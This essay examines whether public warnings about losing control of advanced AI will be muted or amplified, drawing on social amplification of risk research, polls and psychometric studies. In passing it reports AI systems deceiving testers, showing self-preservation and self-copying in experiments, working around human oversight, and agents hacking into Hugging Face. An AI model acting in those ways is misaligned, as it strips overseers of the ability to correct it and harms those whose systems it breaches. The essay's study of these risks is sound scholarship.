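# Why credible warnings about advanced AI might be muted rather than amplified

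## How a warning becomes public concern or neglect

The public and the specialists who study hazards often disagree about which hazards matter. Some hazards that specialists consider minor lead to protests, boycotts and new laws, while others that they consider serious get little response for years. Risk analysts use the term attenuation when a society's concern about a hazard, or its response to it, is weaker than informed assessments warrant, and amplification when it is stronger. Some AI researchers now warn that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. People disagree about whether the public and governments will neglect these warnings, overreact to them, or discount them with good reason, and research on older hazards is the natural place to start looking for an answer.

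The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that its spending had followed public opinion rather than its own experts' assessment of risk. In 1986 the agency's head asked 75 of its professionals to compare 31 environmental problems. They rated indoor air pollution and global warming as relatively high risks and contaminated waste sites as relatively low, while opinion polls showed the public ranking them the other way round, according to the encyclopedia entry *Comparative Risk*. Hammitt, in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, reports that the EPA had not put its resources mainly into the risks its staff considered largest. The EPA Science Advisory Board then reexamined the question with a committee of 39 scientists and other experts, whose priorities included radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock and soil into basements. *Comparing perceptions of risk* sets the experts'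 list beside a March 1990 poll in which only 17% of Americans called radon a very serious problem, while 66% said the same of hazardous waste sites, which the experts had left off.

People in New Jersey reacted very differently to two sources of radon. Many residents ignored state warnings about natural radon under their own houses. But when officials tried to dump radon-emitting soil in a quarry, angry citizens threatened civil disobedience and stopped them, as the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Placing Risk Between Panic and Apathy* recounts. The soil contained waste from an old luminescent-paint factory, and state experts thought the threat it posed was insignificant.

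Experts rank some risks higher than other people do and others lower. Flynn's *Public Perception of Risk* describes a comparison of 15 risk-assessment experts with 40 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. The League members ranked nuclear power as the greatest of 30 risks, while the experts ranked it 20th. However, the experts ranked X-rays 7th, and the League members ranked them 22nd. Both groups were small, and members of one civic organisation do not represent the whole public, but the EPA's much larger exercise supports the same conclusion.

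### Loss of control and credible warnings

Loss of control, in these warnings, means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Official texts differ on how severe the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording for emergency planning because it excludes less serious incidents. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not require the loss to be permanent.

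The kind of loss of control a warning describes affects how people receive it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort scenarios by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They worry that without such distinctions, people will raise alarms over minor events and make others sceptical about the grave ones. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the compatible point that losing control at a lower level, such as over one task, need not mean losing it at higher levels.

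Specialists distinguish active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, an AI system works around human oversight. In the passive kind, people hand over more and more decisions, because of competitive pressure or trust, until nobody can follow those decisions well enough to step in. This might never produce a single event that a newspaper could report.

A warning is credible if it deserves attention given what people knew when they heard it. Its credibility depends on the warner's expertise, evidence and incentives, not on how things turned out. Suppose an engineer correctly estimates a one in ten chance that a dam will fail this winter. The dam will hold nine times out of ten, making the engineer look foolish even though the estimate was right. If the owners respond by reinforcing the dam, the warning has worked, but there is no flood to prove it. Neither case should be called a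 false alarm, a term that fits only when people took costly measures against a hazard that later proved absent or trivial.

Hindsight also creates agreement that nobody had at the time. *It was like the Titanic*, a blog post from Scotland's James Hutton Institute, cites the Grenfell Tower fire in London, after which a consensus formed that the risk had gone unnoticed. Decision-makers do not have that consensus when they need it. Bengio and colleagues call AI's version of this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

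A warning can be judged on the evidence available at the time, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) tried to do in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 experiments on eight properties that could lead an AI system to escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of them independently rated whether each experiment measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence rather than a probability. Most of the properties showed some positive signs, but the evidence on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances) leaned negative, and no experiment scored high on whether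 its result would hold outside the laboratory. The models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, a generation behind the frontier by the paper's own account.

Three of the six authors, including the lead author, list as their first affiliation the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. Their modest verdict runs against any incentive this might give them to overstate the danger. It supports a warning such as "this could happen, and we should find out more and prepare", but not a claim that catastrophe is certain. It also doesn't justify dismissing the warning, because the weak grade comes mostly from limitations in the tests and only rarely from findings that a property was absent.

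### The social amplification of risk framework

The best-known account of what happens to a warning after someone gives it is the social amplification of risk framework, or SARF. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, proposed it to explain why hazards that experts considered minor so often provoked massive reactions. They borrowed from communications theory the picture of a message that passes through a chain of transmitters, each of which strengthens some signals, weakens others, adds or deletes a few, and sends on a new bundle. The authors call these transmitters stations. A station can be the scientist who assesses the risk, the body that manages it, a public agency, a news outlet, an activist group, an opinion leader or a circle of friends. (Confusingly, they also use "amplification" as the name for strengthening and weakening together.)

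A message passed along the chain carries more than facts. One about air pollution might contain a measurement, the inference that the emission threatens health, a judgement that it exceeds the allowable level, and a symbol such as "big business". The authors suspected that adding or deleting symbols may be the most powerful single way to strengthen or weaken a message. The source also affects how people receive it. They will listen to a group of Nobel laureates but not to a press release from the nuclear industry, unless something else in the message makes up for doubts about the industry's impartiality.

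Filtering can begin with scientists. In 1984 the EPA assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was intensely worried about contaminated food and groundwater, and the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol also released a significant amount of the chemical into the air. Politicians, journalists and the public therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water but not from air. The assessment had amplified some of the chemical's risks and attenuated another before journalists reported on it.

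Kasperson and colleagues propose seven steps at each station. Suppose a company reports that one of its AI models misled the people testing it. A news editor sees the report among hundreds of others and may drop it, because any station takes in only a fraction of what reaches it (filtering). A reader who sees the story has to work out what it means, for instance whether "misled" implies intent (decoding), and then draws conclusions using mental shortcuts (processing). The reader attaches values to the conclusion, such as that nobody should sell what they cannot control, or that useful technology is worth some risk. Friends and colleagues confirm this reading or talk the reader out of it. The reader then forms an intention to tolerate the risk or do something about it. The last step is to act on that intention, which could mean writing to a legislator or ignoring the matter.

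Some experimental evidence suggests that messages degrade as people pass them on. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022), a review led by the first author of the 1988 paper, cites a study in which people passed information about a risk along chains of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and those in different chains grew less alike.

The framework divides the whole process into two stages, the transfer of information and society's response to it. In the transfer stage, four properties of the information affect how much concern arrives at the other end:

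- **Volume.** Repeated stories draw attention to one problem and away from its competitors, whether or not the stories are accurate. Balanced coverage may not help, since it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them, in a phrase the authors take from the physicist Alvin Weinberg.
- **Dispute.** When experts argue in public, people become less sure of the facts and less inclined to believe official spokespersons. The 1988 paper predicts more concern as a result, but only where people already fear the hazard.
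- **Dramatisation.** During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a report that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days frightened people around the world.
- **Symbolic connotations.** Nuclear energy calls up mushroom clouds, and a waste disposal facility becomes a "dump". Solar power suggests warmth and comfort.

People then interpret the information that reaches them, and the paper describes four pathways by which they do so. One is "heuristics and values". Nobody can examine every risk in detail, so individuals rely on rules of thumb and their own values. Another pathway involves groups. When a risk becomes a cause in a political conflict, positions harden, new recruits join, and members interpret later information according to the side they have taken.

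The pathway that matters most for AI is probably signal value, meaning how far an event suggests that a hazard is new, worse than people thought, or out of its managers' control. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little stir beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause uproar if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Events other than accidents can also have high signal value. The paper's examples include an official who resigns on grounds of conscience, which may lead the public to infer that the managers are hiding something.

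The remaining pathway is stigma. Places such as Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical waste dump, acquire an image so bad that people avoid them.

Responses have consequences of their own, which spread like ripples from a stone dropped into a pond. Probably nobody will die from the radioactivity released at Three Mile Island, yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and brought stricter regulation and more public opposition to the whole industry. It also raised the physical danger in one respect, because operators worldwide shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, and these are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

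Kasperson and colleagues discuss attenuation less than amplification, but they give indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins (strong carcinogens found in peanut butter) as examples. These risks were significant and well documented, yet the public showed relatively little interest in them. They also insist that some attenuation is indispensable, because people meet many risks every day and could not function if they responded to each in proportion. Attenuation becomes a problem when people play down a risk that needed a response. So evidence that the public pays little attention to AI risk would not by itself show that anything had gone wrong.

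Concern about a hazard might be muted when the factors that amplify it are reversed, so that there are few stories, no drama, no ugly symbol, and a familiar setting. The New Jersey case fits this explanation, because the paint-factory soil came from industry and officials were trying to put it near people who did not want it, whereas natural radon had no culprit. The 1988 paper does say that a hazard's wider effects often depend less on deaths and injuries than on whether people can assign blame and consider its managers fair and competent. But this explanation is an interpretation of the framework, and researchers have tested it far less than they have studied amplification. The 2022 review found that most of the literature concerns amplification, although it describes attenuation as just as common.

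### Concern, priority and action

People can respond to a warning at three levels. Concern means they say a risk is serious. Priority means they rank it above other problems competing for the same attention and money. Action means they spend money or effort, or give something up, to address it, such as by passing a law, paying for a repair or dropping a profitable product.

A warning can succeed at one level and fail at the next. The 1990 poll shows why concern is the easiest to win. It reported opinions on each hazard separately, and people could call as many of them very serious as they liked. Sixty per cent said this of damage to the ozone layer, 60% of oil spills, 52% of pesticides and 48% of climate change. These figures don't show what people would have given up first. An agency with a fixed budget has to choose, and the EPA's choices followed public concern rather than its own staff's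 estimates. Experts were worried about radon but most of the public was not, and Flynn lists it among the areas of relatively high risk that got little effort from the agency.

SARF partly reflects the distinction. It separates forming an intention from carrying it out, and it accounts for how coverage of one problem takes attention from others. But it has no separate step for priority, which is a gap when applying it to governments. A legislator may sincerely believe that AI could escape human control and still spend the year working on housing.

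The levels also require different evidence. A poll that asks whether AI is dangerous measures concern. Asking people to rank issues or divide a budget shows how much priority they give it. Laws, spending and changed behaviour are evidence of action. Someone who claims that the public has "woken up" to a risk, or is "asleep" to it, usually means only one of these.

### Criticisms of the framework

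The most common complaint about SARF is that it explains everything afterwards and predicts nothing. If a hazard causes uproar, the framework's stations are said to have amplified it, and if it doesn't, they are said to have attenuated it. The 1988 paper called SARF a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict public responses. More than three decades later, Kasperson and colleagues still describe it as a framework and not a theory. They reply that a framework can be useful without predicting, because it can organise evidence, suggest hypotheses for others to test, and help officials plan how to talk to the public.

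That reply is largely a concession. The review itself discusses the American opioid crisis, where Cantor and colleagues found that SARF helped them understand why the response stayed muted before 2011 while the signs of trouble grew, but did not help them judge whether any given response was appropriate. They also found that it gives too little weight to economic incentives, a serious weakness when studying an industry with as much money at stake as AI. Researchers have put more effort into measuring news coverage than into working out how it changes minds, and the chapter *After amplification* calls the media's role as a station a core unresolved question. SARF can suggest where to look for reasons that warnings about AI might fade, but it cannot predict whether they will.

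A deeper objection goes back to Steve Rayner's and Arie Rip's 1988 commentaries on the original paper. Saying that society has amplified or attenuated a risk seems to imply that there is a correct level, which in practice experts supply. Rayner objected that this makes no sense where experts are lacking or cannot agree, and that it treats risk as a signal coming from outside society. Rip worried that risk managers would try to correct the public's mistakes when the mistake might be in the expert assessment. According to the James Hutton Institute post, the framework has no scale or midpoint, so nobody can say how much coverage of a disease outbreak is too much.

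Kasperson, Renn and colleagues denied that there is "true" and "distorted" risk. This fits poorly with the rest of their paper, which starts from hazards that are minor "as assessed by technical experts" and treats the public's reaction as what needs explaining.

*Social risk amplification as an attribution* (Busby and Duckett, 2012) treats amplification as something that people accuse one another of, an idea the 2022 review endorses as an answer to Rayner and Rip. Farmers, officials, scientists and parents all explain why others see a risk differently, and accusations of amplification, such as "scare-mongering" and "crying wolf", are much older than any framework for studying it. *Managing the social amplification of risk* (Busby and Onggo, 2012) describes the fieldwork behind this idea, which consisted of interviews and focus groups with about 70 people on animal diseases that can infect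 humans. The researchers had expected lay people to correct their first impressions after hearing authoritative statements from experts, but they found no sign of it. People kept their own view and attributed the other side's to ignorance, self-interest or, in one group, a conspiracy between industry and government.

Busby and Onggo then built a computer simulation in which a public and a risk manager each discount what the other says in this way. Their views of the risk diverged much more than in a version where risk had a true level, and some anxiety remained after the outbreak had ended. The simulation only shows what its assumptions imply, and the interviews covered a few livestock diseases in Britain. Still, the pattern resembles arguments about AI, where one side says "hype" and the other says "complacency".

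If amplification and attenuation are accusations, then anyone who calls warnings about AI "muted" is taking a side in the argument and in effect asking for more action. The word is still usable, but only without the assumption that there is a single correct response from which to measure the shortfall. Busby and Onggo themselves say that large gaps between what different groups believe are worth studying whether or not anyone can know which group will prove right.

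Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and some saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. A weak response is attenuated relative to the views of the two more worried groups, but not relative to the whole range, because anyone who finds the scenario implausible may want no response at all. Still, an official who cannot tell which group is right has no good reason to act as though the least worried one is.

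Attenuation can also mean that a station passes on a weaker message than it received, which can be judged without deciding how large the risk is. Fjaeran and Aven (2021), in *Making visible the less visible*, argue that risk assessments should state how strong the knowledge behind them is, and that doing so can prevent attenuation or keep it from spreading. If experts report that they disagree, that the tests are poor and that the harm might be irreversible, a minister's briefing that reduces this to "no evidence of danger" attenuates the message, whoever turns out to be right about AI. A headline announcing that scientists expect extinction would amplify the same report.

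The three levels of response also offer a way to identify attenuation without settling which experts are correct. If a government officially calls loss of control a grave risk but neither ranks it above lesser problems nor spends anything on it, its response falls short of its own assessment.

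## The case that warnings about AI will be muted

Some researchers who worry about AI expect other people to ignore their concerns, and they count this among the dangers. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) survey technical research that might lower the chance of AI causing human extinction. They also list four social conditions that would make a catastrophe more likely: reckless races between developers, machines displacing people from the economy, people growing weaker through reliance on AI, and impaired discourse. Discourse is impaired, in their sense, when people and institutions fail to assess and address the risk together "as a result of difficulties encountered in communicating about existential safety".

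Critch and Krueger describe four ways warnings about AI could be muted. If worried people raise too many alarms that turn out to be unreasonable, others will stop listening. Views on AI risk could become tied to political parties, as views on climate change have. Researchers might decide that some of what they know is too dangerous to share, and so stop working on it together. Finally, the subject sounds like science fiction. Critch and Krueger quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who feared it would be hard to convince a public used to films about the end of the world that real catastrophes could happen.

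Experts may also soften their warnings before sharing them. Critch and Krueger cite work arguing that climate scientists understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist, and that concern for reputation can affect which problems scientists choose to study. In 2020 they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed extinction from AI explicitly and at length, and they suspected that sensational press coverage had put some academics off. Worried researchers must therefore choose between risking a false alarm and understating the danger. Critch and Krueger do not estimate how likely any of this is.

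### Why nobody wants to be first

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that no event before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) will make it socially safe to be alarmed. AGI is AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual work.

The argument starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley. They had students complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. In later variations, a student who was alone responded 75% of the time, but one sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone tries to look calm while checking the reactions of others,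 who are also trying to look calm.

A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Once it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky concludes that people stay in their seats because they fear looking foolish, and that they may mistake this fear for a belief that a fire is unlikely.

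Yudkowsky writes that with AI, "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". Whenever a computer does something that seemed to require intelligence, observers can decide that the task was easier than they had thought. Many drew that conclusion about chess after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Leading scientists had published criteria for believing that AGI was near, but Yudkowsky thought none of them could serve as an alarm. Some scientists would believe it when they could see how to build AGI with their current tools, or when an AI seemed smart in conversation, but by then AGI might already exist. Others were waiting for their own work to stop feeling difficult, which might never happen because companies pay their best engineers to work on whatever is still hard.

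Yudkowsky also doubted that the experts who called AGI distant had thought it through. At a conference where most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. In a survey of 352 researchers, those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Those asked when machines could take over every occupation gave the same chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky attributed the gap to respondents' sense of what they were supposed to say. A reader who replied to the essay suggested instead that the second group had first been asked to date the automation of particular occupations, and so had to give a later date for all of them. Another reader confirmed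 the order of the questions.

The essay is about when AGI will arrive, and people can be alarmed about AI without agreeing on a date. Concern can also become respectable in other ways. One reader pointed out that people leave a building when the alarm rings partly because they practised at school, which suggests that governments could rehearse a response to an agreed sign, even an arbitrary one. Public statements by prominent scientists can also partly serve as an alarm, by showing each worried researcher that others are worried. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a widely covered statement on extinction risk in 2023. However, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found little strong evidence that it or similar appeals had increased public interest in regulating AI. If they are right, embarrassment was not the only obstacle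 to that interest.

### Hidden hazards and systemic risks

Warnings about AI may also be muted because the hazard is invisible. Skotnes, Hansen and Krøvel (2021), in *Risk and Crisis Communication about Invisible Hazards*, point out that people who cannot see, smell or touch a danger rely on others to tell them about it, so their judgement of the risk depends largely on trust. They cite research which found that few householders fixed a radon problem even after learning that their own home had high levels.

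A hazard can also stay hidden for reasons that have nothing to do with the senses. In a 1991 chapter called "Hidden Hazards", Roger and Jeanne Kasperson, two of the authors of SARF, distinguished five types:

- **Global elusive hazards** build up slowly, with long delays and diffuse effects, in a world too divided to respond as one.
- **Ideological hazards** go unnoticed because a society's values and assumptions play down the harm or exalt the benefits.
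- **Marginal hazards** fall on people at the edges of society, out of sight of those at its centre.
- **Amplification-driven hazards** have secondary consequences that ordinary risk assessments miss and that can grow before anyone intervenes.
- **Value-threatening hazards** change institutions and ways of life faster than a society can adapt.

Passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions, is a good example of a global elusive hazard. It is also value-threatening, and partly ideological wherever people assume that more capable technology is always an improvement. Loss of control does not fit the marginal type, since a disaster on this scale would also reach people at the centre of society. Nor is it mainly amplification-driven, because the warnings are about direct harm. Active loss of control, in which an AI system works around its overseers, fits the typology less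 well, because if people caught it they would have an event, a date and a company to blame.

The typology helps explain neglect but cannot predict it. Climate change is as clear an example of a global elusive hazard as any, yet 48% of Americans already called it very serious in the 1990 poll.

Schweizer, Goble and Renn (2022) offer a more recent explanation in *Social perception of systemic risks*. They think systemic risks often get less public attention than they require. A conventional risk is limited in place and time, has a simple chain of causes, and can be reduced by a well-aimed intervention. Systemic risks are complex and cross borders. Their causes make harm more or less likely without determining it, and they may pass a tipping point after which things change abruptly. Loss of control over AI, as the people warning about it describe it, has all these features.

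The Research Institute for Sustainability's *Why Systemic Risks Are Often Underestimated* (2021) lists several reasons people underestimate such risks, starting with psychological distance. Until a system reaches its tipping point, the danger seems far away in space and time, and afterwards it is too late for countermeasures. The causes are also ambiguous. Scientists cannot offer a single definite forecast, and people see hedged findings as unfinished and hard to act on, even when the analysis is sound. Distrust of the science makes this worse, because few people can check the arguments themselves, and changing or conflicting evidence leaves many frustrated and fatalistic. People also wonder what difference they can make while large corporations carry on as before, and some put their faith in future technology, such as geoengineering.

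Most of this reasoning comes from climate change, but action on AI should be easier in at least one way. Almost everyone contributes to carbon emissions, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, so a voter can demand controls on them without giving up much. Kasperson and colleagues also note in their 2022 review that societies sometimes amplify systemic risks.

Invisibility is not enough to mute a warning either. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) uses low-level radiation as a leading example of a risk that experts consider minor and the public fears. People tend to underrate radiation from medical scans but are alarmed by radiation from nuclear plants, though both are invisible. The virus that causes COVID-19 is also invisible, and governments locked down whole countries to fight it.

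### Where a warning would lose strength

The case for muting is therefore stronger if several mechanisms work together. The four most relevant to AI are invisible harm, weak trust in institutions, disagreement among experts, and economic interest. The 2022 review condenses SARF's seven steps to five, from filtering signals to changing behaviour. The table matches each mechanism to the step where it would probably have the most effect, although any of them could act at other steps.

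| Mechanism | Main step | How it would weaken a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible harm | Filtering | Editors and officials have no victims or pictures to show, so they choose a more vivid problem. |
| Weak institutional trust | Decoding | People hear a company's warning as marketing, or an agency's as a bid for more power. |
| Expert disagreement | Processing | People infer that the danger is unproven and can wait. |
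| Economic interest | Attaching values and changing behaviour | Profits, jobs and national advantage count against precaution, and those who would pay for it resist. |

Two of these mechanisms could amplify warnings instead. Distrust of experts can raise people's sense of risk as well as lower it, as the 2022 review acknowledges, and the 1988 paper predicted that public disputes would increase concern about hazards people already fear. Economic interest is a more dependable obstacle because it can stop people from acting on a warning they fully believe.

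### Low concern, or concern without action

The claim that warnings will be muted has two versions. In one, most people never become worried, because they don't hear the warning, don't understand it or don't believe it. In the other, they worry but rank other problems higher, and their governments do little. Yudkowsky's argument, that people hide their alarm to avoid looking foolish, falls somewhere between the two. If he is right, an anonymous poll should find more worry than anyone would guess from public conversation.

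The polls better support the second version. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls, a steady share of around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But in their own June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The low-concern version still has some support, since other surveys find that both experts and the public consider catastrophe from AI unlikely, though people can evidently worry about something they don't expect to happen.

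In a separate test of messages on 1,063 people, Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about extinction had the least potential to mobilise respondents in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The test did not show whether anyone went on to join a campaign or write to a legislator. The researchers set out to mobilise the public, so they have a practical interest in finding which message works best, though a campaigner who believes in the extinction risk would presumably have preferred a different result.

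### How small losses add up

A warning could almost disappear without anyone suppressing it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a warning goes through five stages, and each passes on 60% of the strength it receives. If it starts at 100, it falls to 60, then 36, then about 22, then 13, and finally about 8, even though no single editor, official or reader has been especially negligent.

One strong amplifier makes a large difference. If four stages still pass on 60% but the other triples what it receives, about 39% of the signal survives. Multiplying the signal by about 7.7 at that stage would cancel the other four stages' losses. The amplifier's position in the chain doesn't affect this arithmetic, but in practice an editor who drops the story leaves later stages with nothing to amplify.

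The result depends heavily on the numbers. If each stage passes on 80% of the signal, about a third survives. A dramatic event might affect every stage at once, giving editors a story, readers a clear meaning and legislators a reason to act. If each stage then passed on 120%, the signal would end up about two and a half times as strong. Real warnings also travel by many routes, and one that a newspaper ignores may still reach a minister through an adviser. The example shows that modest losses can compound, but not that each stage of the response to AI loses anything.

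### What would count against it

Anyone who expects low concern should predict that most people will say they aren't worried about losing control of AI, even when asked directly. The 60% figure is already evidence against that. Anyone who expects concern without action should predict that AI will stay low on lists of priorities, that governments will prefer declarations and voluntary commitments to binding rules, and that spending on safety will stay small compared with what companies spend on building more powerful systems. More news coverage or another open letter would not refute this second view, because neither requires anyone to give anything up.

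The claim that warnings will be muted could become impossible to disprove if its proponents cite both indifference and worry in polls as evidence for it. They need to say in advance what level of action would change their minds. A reasonable test is whether a major government passes a binding law aimed at loss of control, over the objections of the companies that would bear its costs and before a disaster forces it to act. If several governments did so and enforced the rules, the claim would be very hard to defend.

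## The case that warnings about AI will be amplified

People who expect warnings about AI to be amplified have a precedent in nuclear power, which the public has long considered more dangerous than experts do. AI shares several features that seem to have made nuclear power frightening. It is new, few people understand it, its worst outcomes could kill huge numbers of people at once, and individuals can do little to protect themselves. If these features drive public reactions, people may demand strict controls on AI after a minor accident, or even without one.

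### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists began measuring such features in the 1970s. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, describe the procedure. Participants rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

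- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether the harm is immediate or delayed
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well scientists understand it
- whether skill or care can prevent harm
- how new the risk is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many related ratings, and found two. Hazards high on "dread risk" could kill many people at once, were likely to be fatal, and provoked gut-level fear. Hazards high on "unknown risk" were new and involuntary, had delayed effects, and seemed poorly understood by scientists and the people exposed. In later studies, lack of control was also part of dread risk. Researchers call this approach the psychometric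 paradigm.

Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) reported that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted its risks reduced and the stricter the regulation they favoured. One plausible reason is that people can reduce the risk from a power mower by handling it carefully, but they rely on government to make a reactor safer. Unfamiliarity adds to the pressure for regulation by raising an accident's signal value, since people who don't understand a system can't tell whether its first failure was a fluke.

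Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study in 2013, using responses from 75 Americans recruited online. The ranking of risks had hardly changed. Participants were told to consider the risk of dying, yet they ranked nuclear power second only to handguns and well above motor vehicles, which kill far more people than nuclear power does. Dread had more influence than in the original study.

The two factors describe average opinion better than individual opinion. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokolowska and Rey (2025) surveyed 382 people and added newer concerns such as global warming and fake news. They found both factors in the averaged ratings but only modest support for them in individual ratings. *Public health crisis as a stress test*, which covers American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, found that lack of control and involuntary exposure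 formed a separate third factor for half of these. This complicates predictions about AI, because the warnings are about lack of control, which may not affect people the same way dread does.

### Where people place AI

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, measured dread and unfamiliarity for AI. In April 2025 they surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, on seven digital hazards. Generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text and images) scored 4.50 out of 7 on unfamiliarity, far above the 3.56 for sharing information on social media, which ranked second. It scored 4.39 on dread, ranking fourth behind malware, identity theft and password theft. The researchers place it in the high-dread, high-unfamiliarity region of their map, apart from the other six hazards.

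However, the same people did not consider generative AI especially risky. They gave it 3.94 out of 7 for overall risk, lower than everything except browsing the internet, while password theft scored 6.34. People who dreaded AI more tended to rate it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but finding it unfamiliar, the factor on which AI stood out, was almost unrelated to perceived risk (−0.05). Respondents were judging a tool they might use at work, and might have answered very differently about an AI system that nobody could shut down.

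*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 scenarios, including the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and were more inclined to slow AI development. Both groups thought existential disasters less likely than economic or ethical harms but much worse if they happened. The survey did not measure dread or unfamiliarity, but this is roughly the profile of a dreaded hazard, and the gap between voters and experts resembles the one over nuclear power.

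The 120 experts may not represent their field, since the researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to find them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether the voters were too alarmed or the experts too complacent.

People may fear AI less if they find it useful. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a consistent pattern in which people see technologies they find useful as safer. Sokolowska and Rey found this relationship to be very strong within individuals. Few people ever had regular contact with a nuclear reactor, but someone who relies on a chatbot every day may come to find AI both more useful and more familiar, and so less frightening.

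### Events that suggest worse to come

The 1988 paper that introduced SARF lists five events with potentially high signal value and the message the public might take from each. All five have a counterpart in AI.

| Event in the 1988 list | What people may conclude | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A report that industrial chemicals are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared | Prominent researchers warn of human extinction |
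| Regulators or company officials resign "in conscience" | The managers are hiding the risks | Safety staff resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 |
| Waste spreads beyond a disposal site | The managers are not in control | OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| Scientists dispute whether a health study is valid | The experts do not understand the hazard | Researchers disagree about what laboratory tests of AI deception prove |
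| Regulators say that a contaminant poses very little risk compared with other hazards | The managers do not care about the people harmed | Commentators describe a 3% chance of extinction as low |

Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain wrote *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) to calm fears about AI. They cite AI experts who put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 3%, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, who put it at 0.38%, and they conclude that the threat is low. But few people would accept a 3% chance of human extinction from any other technology, so the paper could easily alarm the readers it was meant to reassure.

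The resemblance is suggestive, but Kasperson and colleagues offered the list as illustrations and did not measure how the public reacted to such events. The descriptions are also so broad that most controversial technologies could probably match several of them. And people have to hear about a resignation, and believe the person who resigned, before they can take it as a sign that managers are hiding something.

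### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island probably killed nobody, but it caused a large reaction. In March 1979 a valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, and part of the reactor's core melted. Kasperson and colleagues write that few accidents in American history have cost society so much. They thought it might even have made people more worried about unrelated technologies, such as chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. They also cite Allan Mazur, who argued that the number of news stories about the accident helped define the issue.

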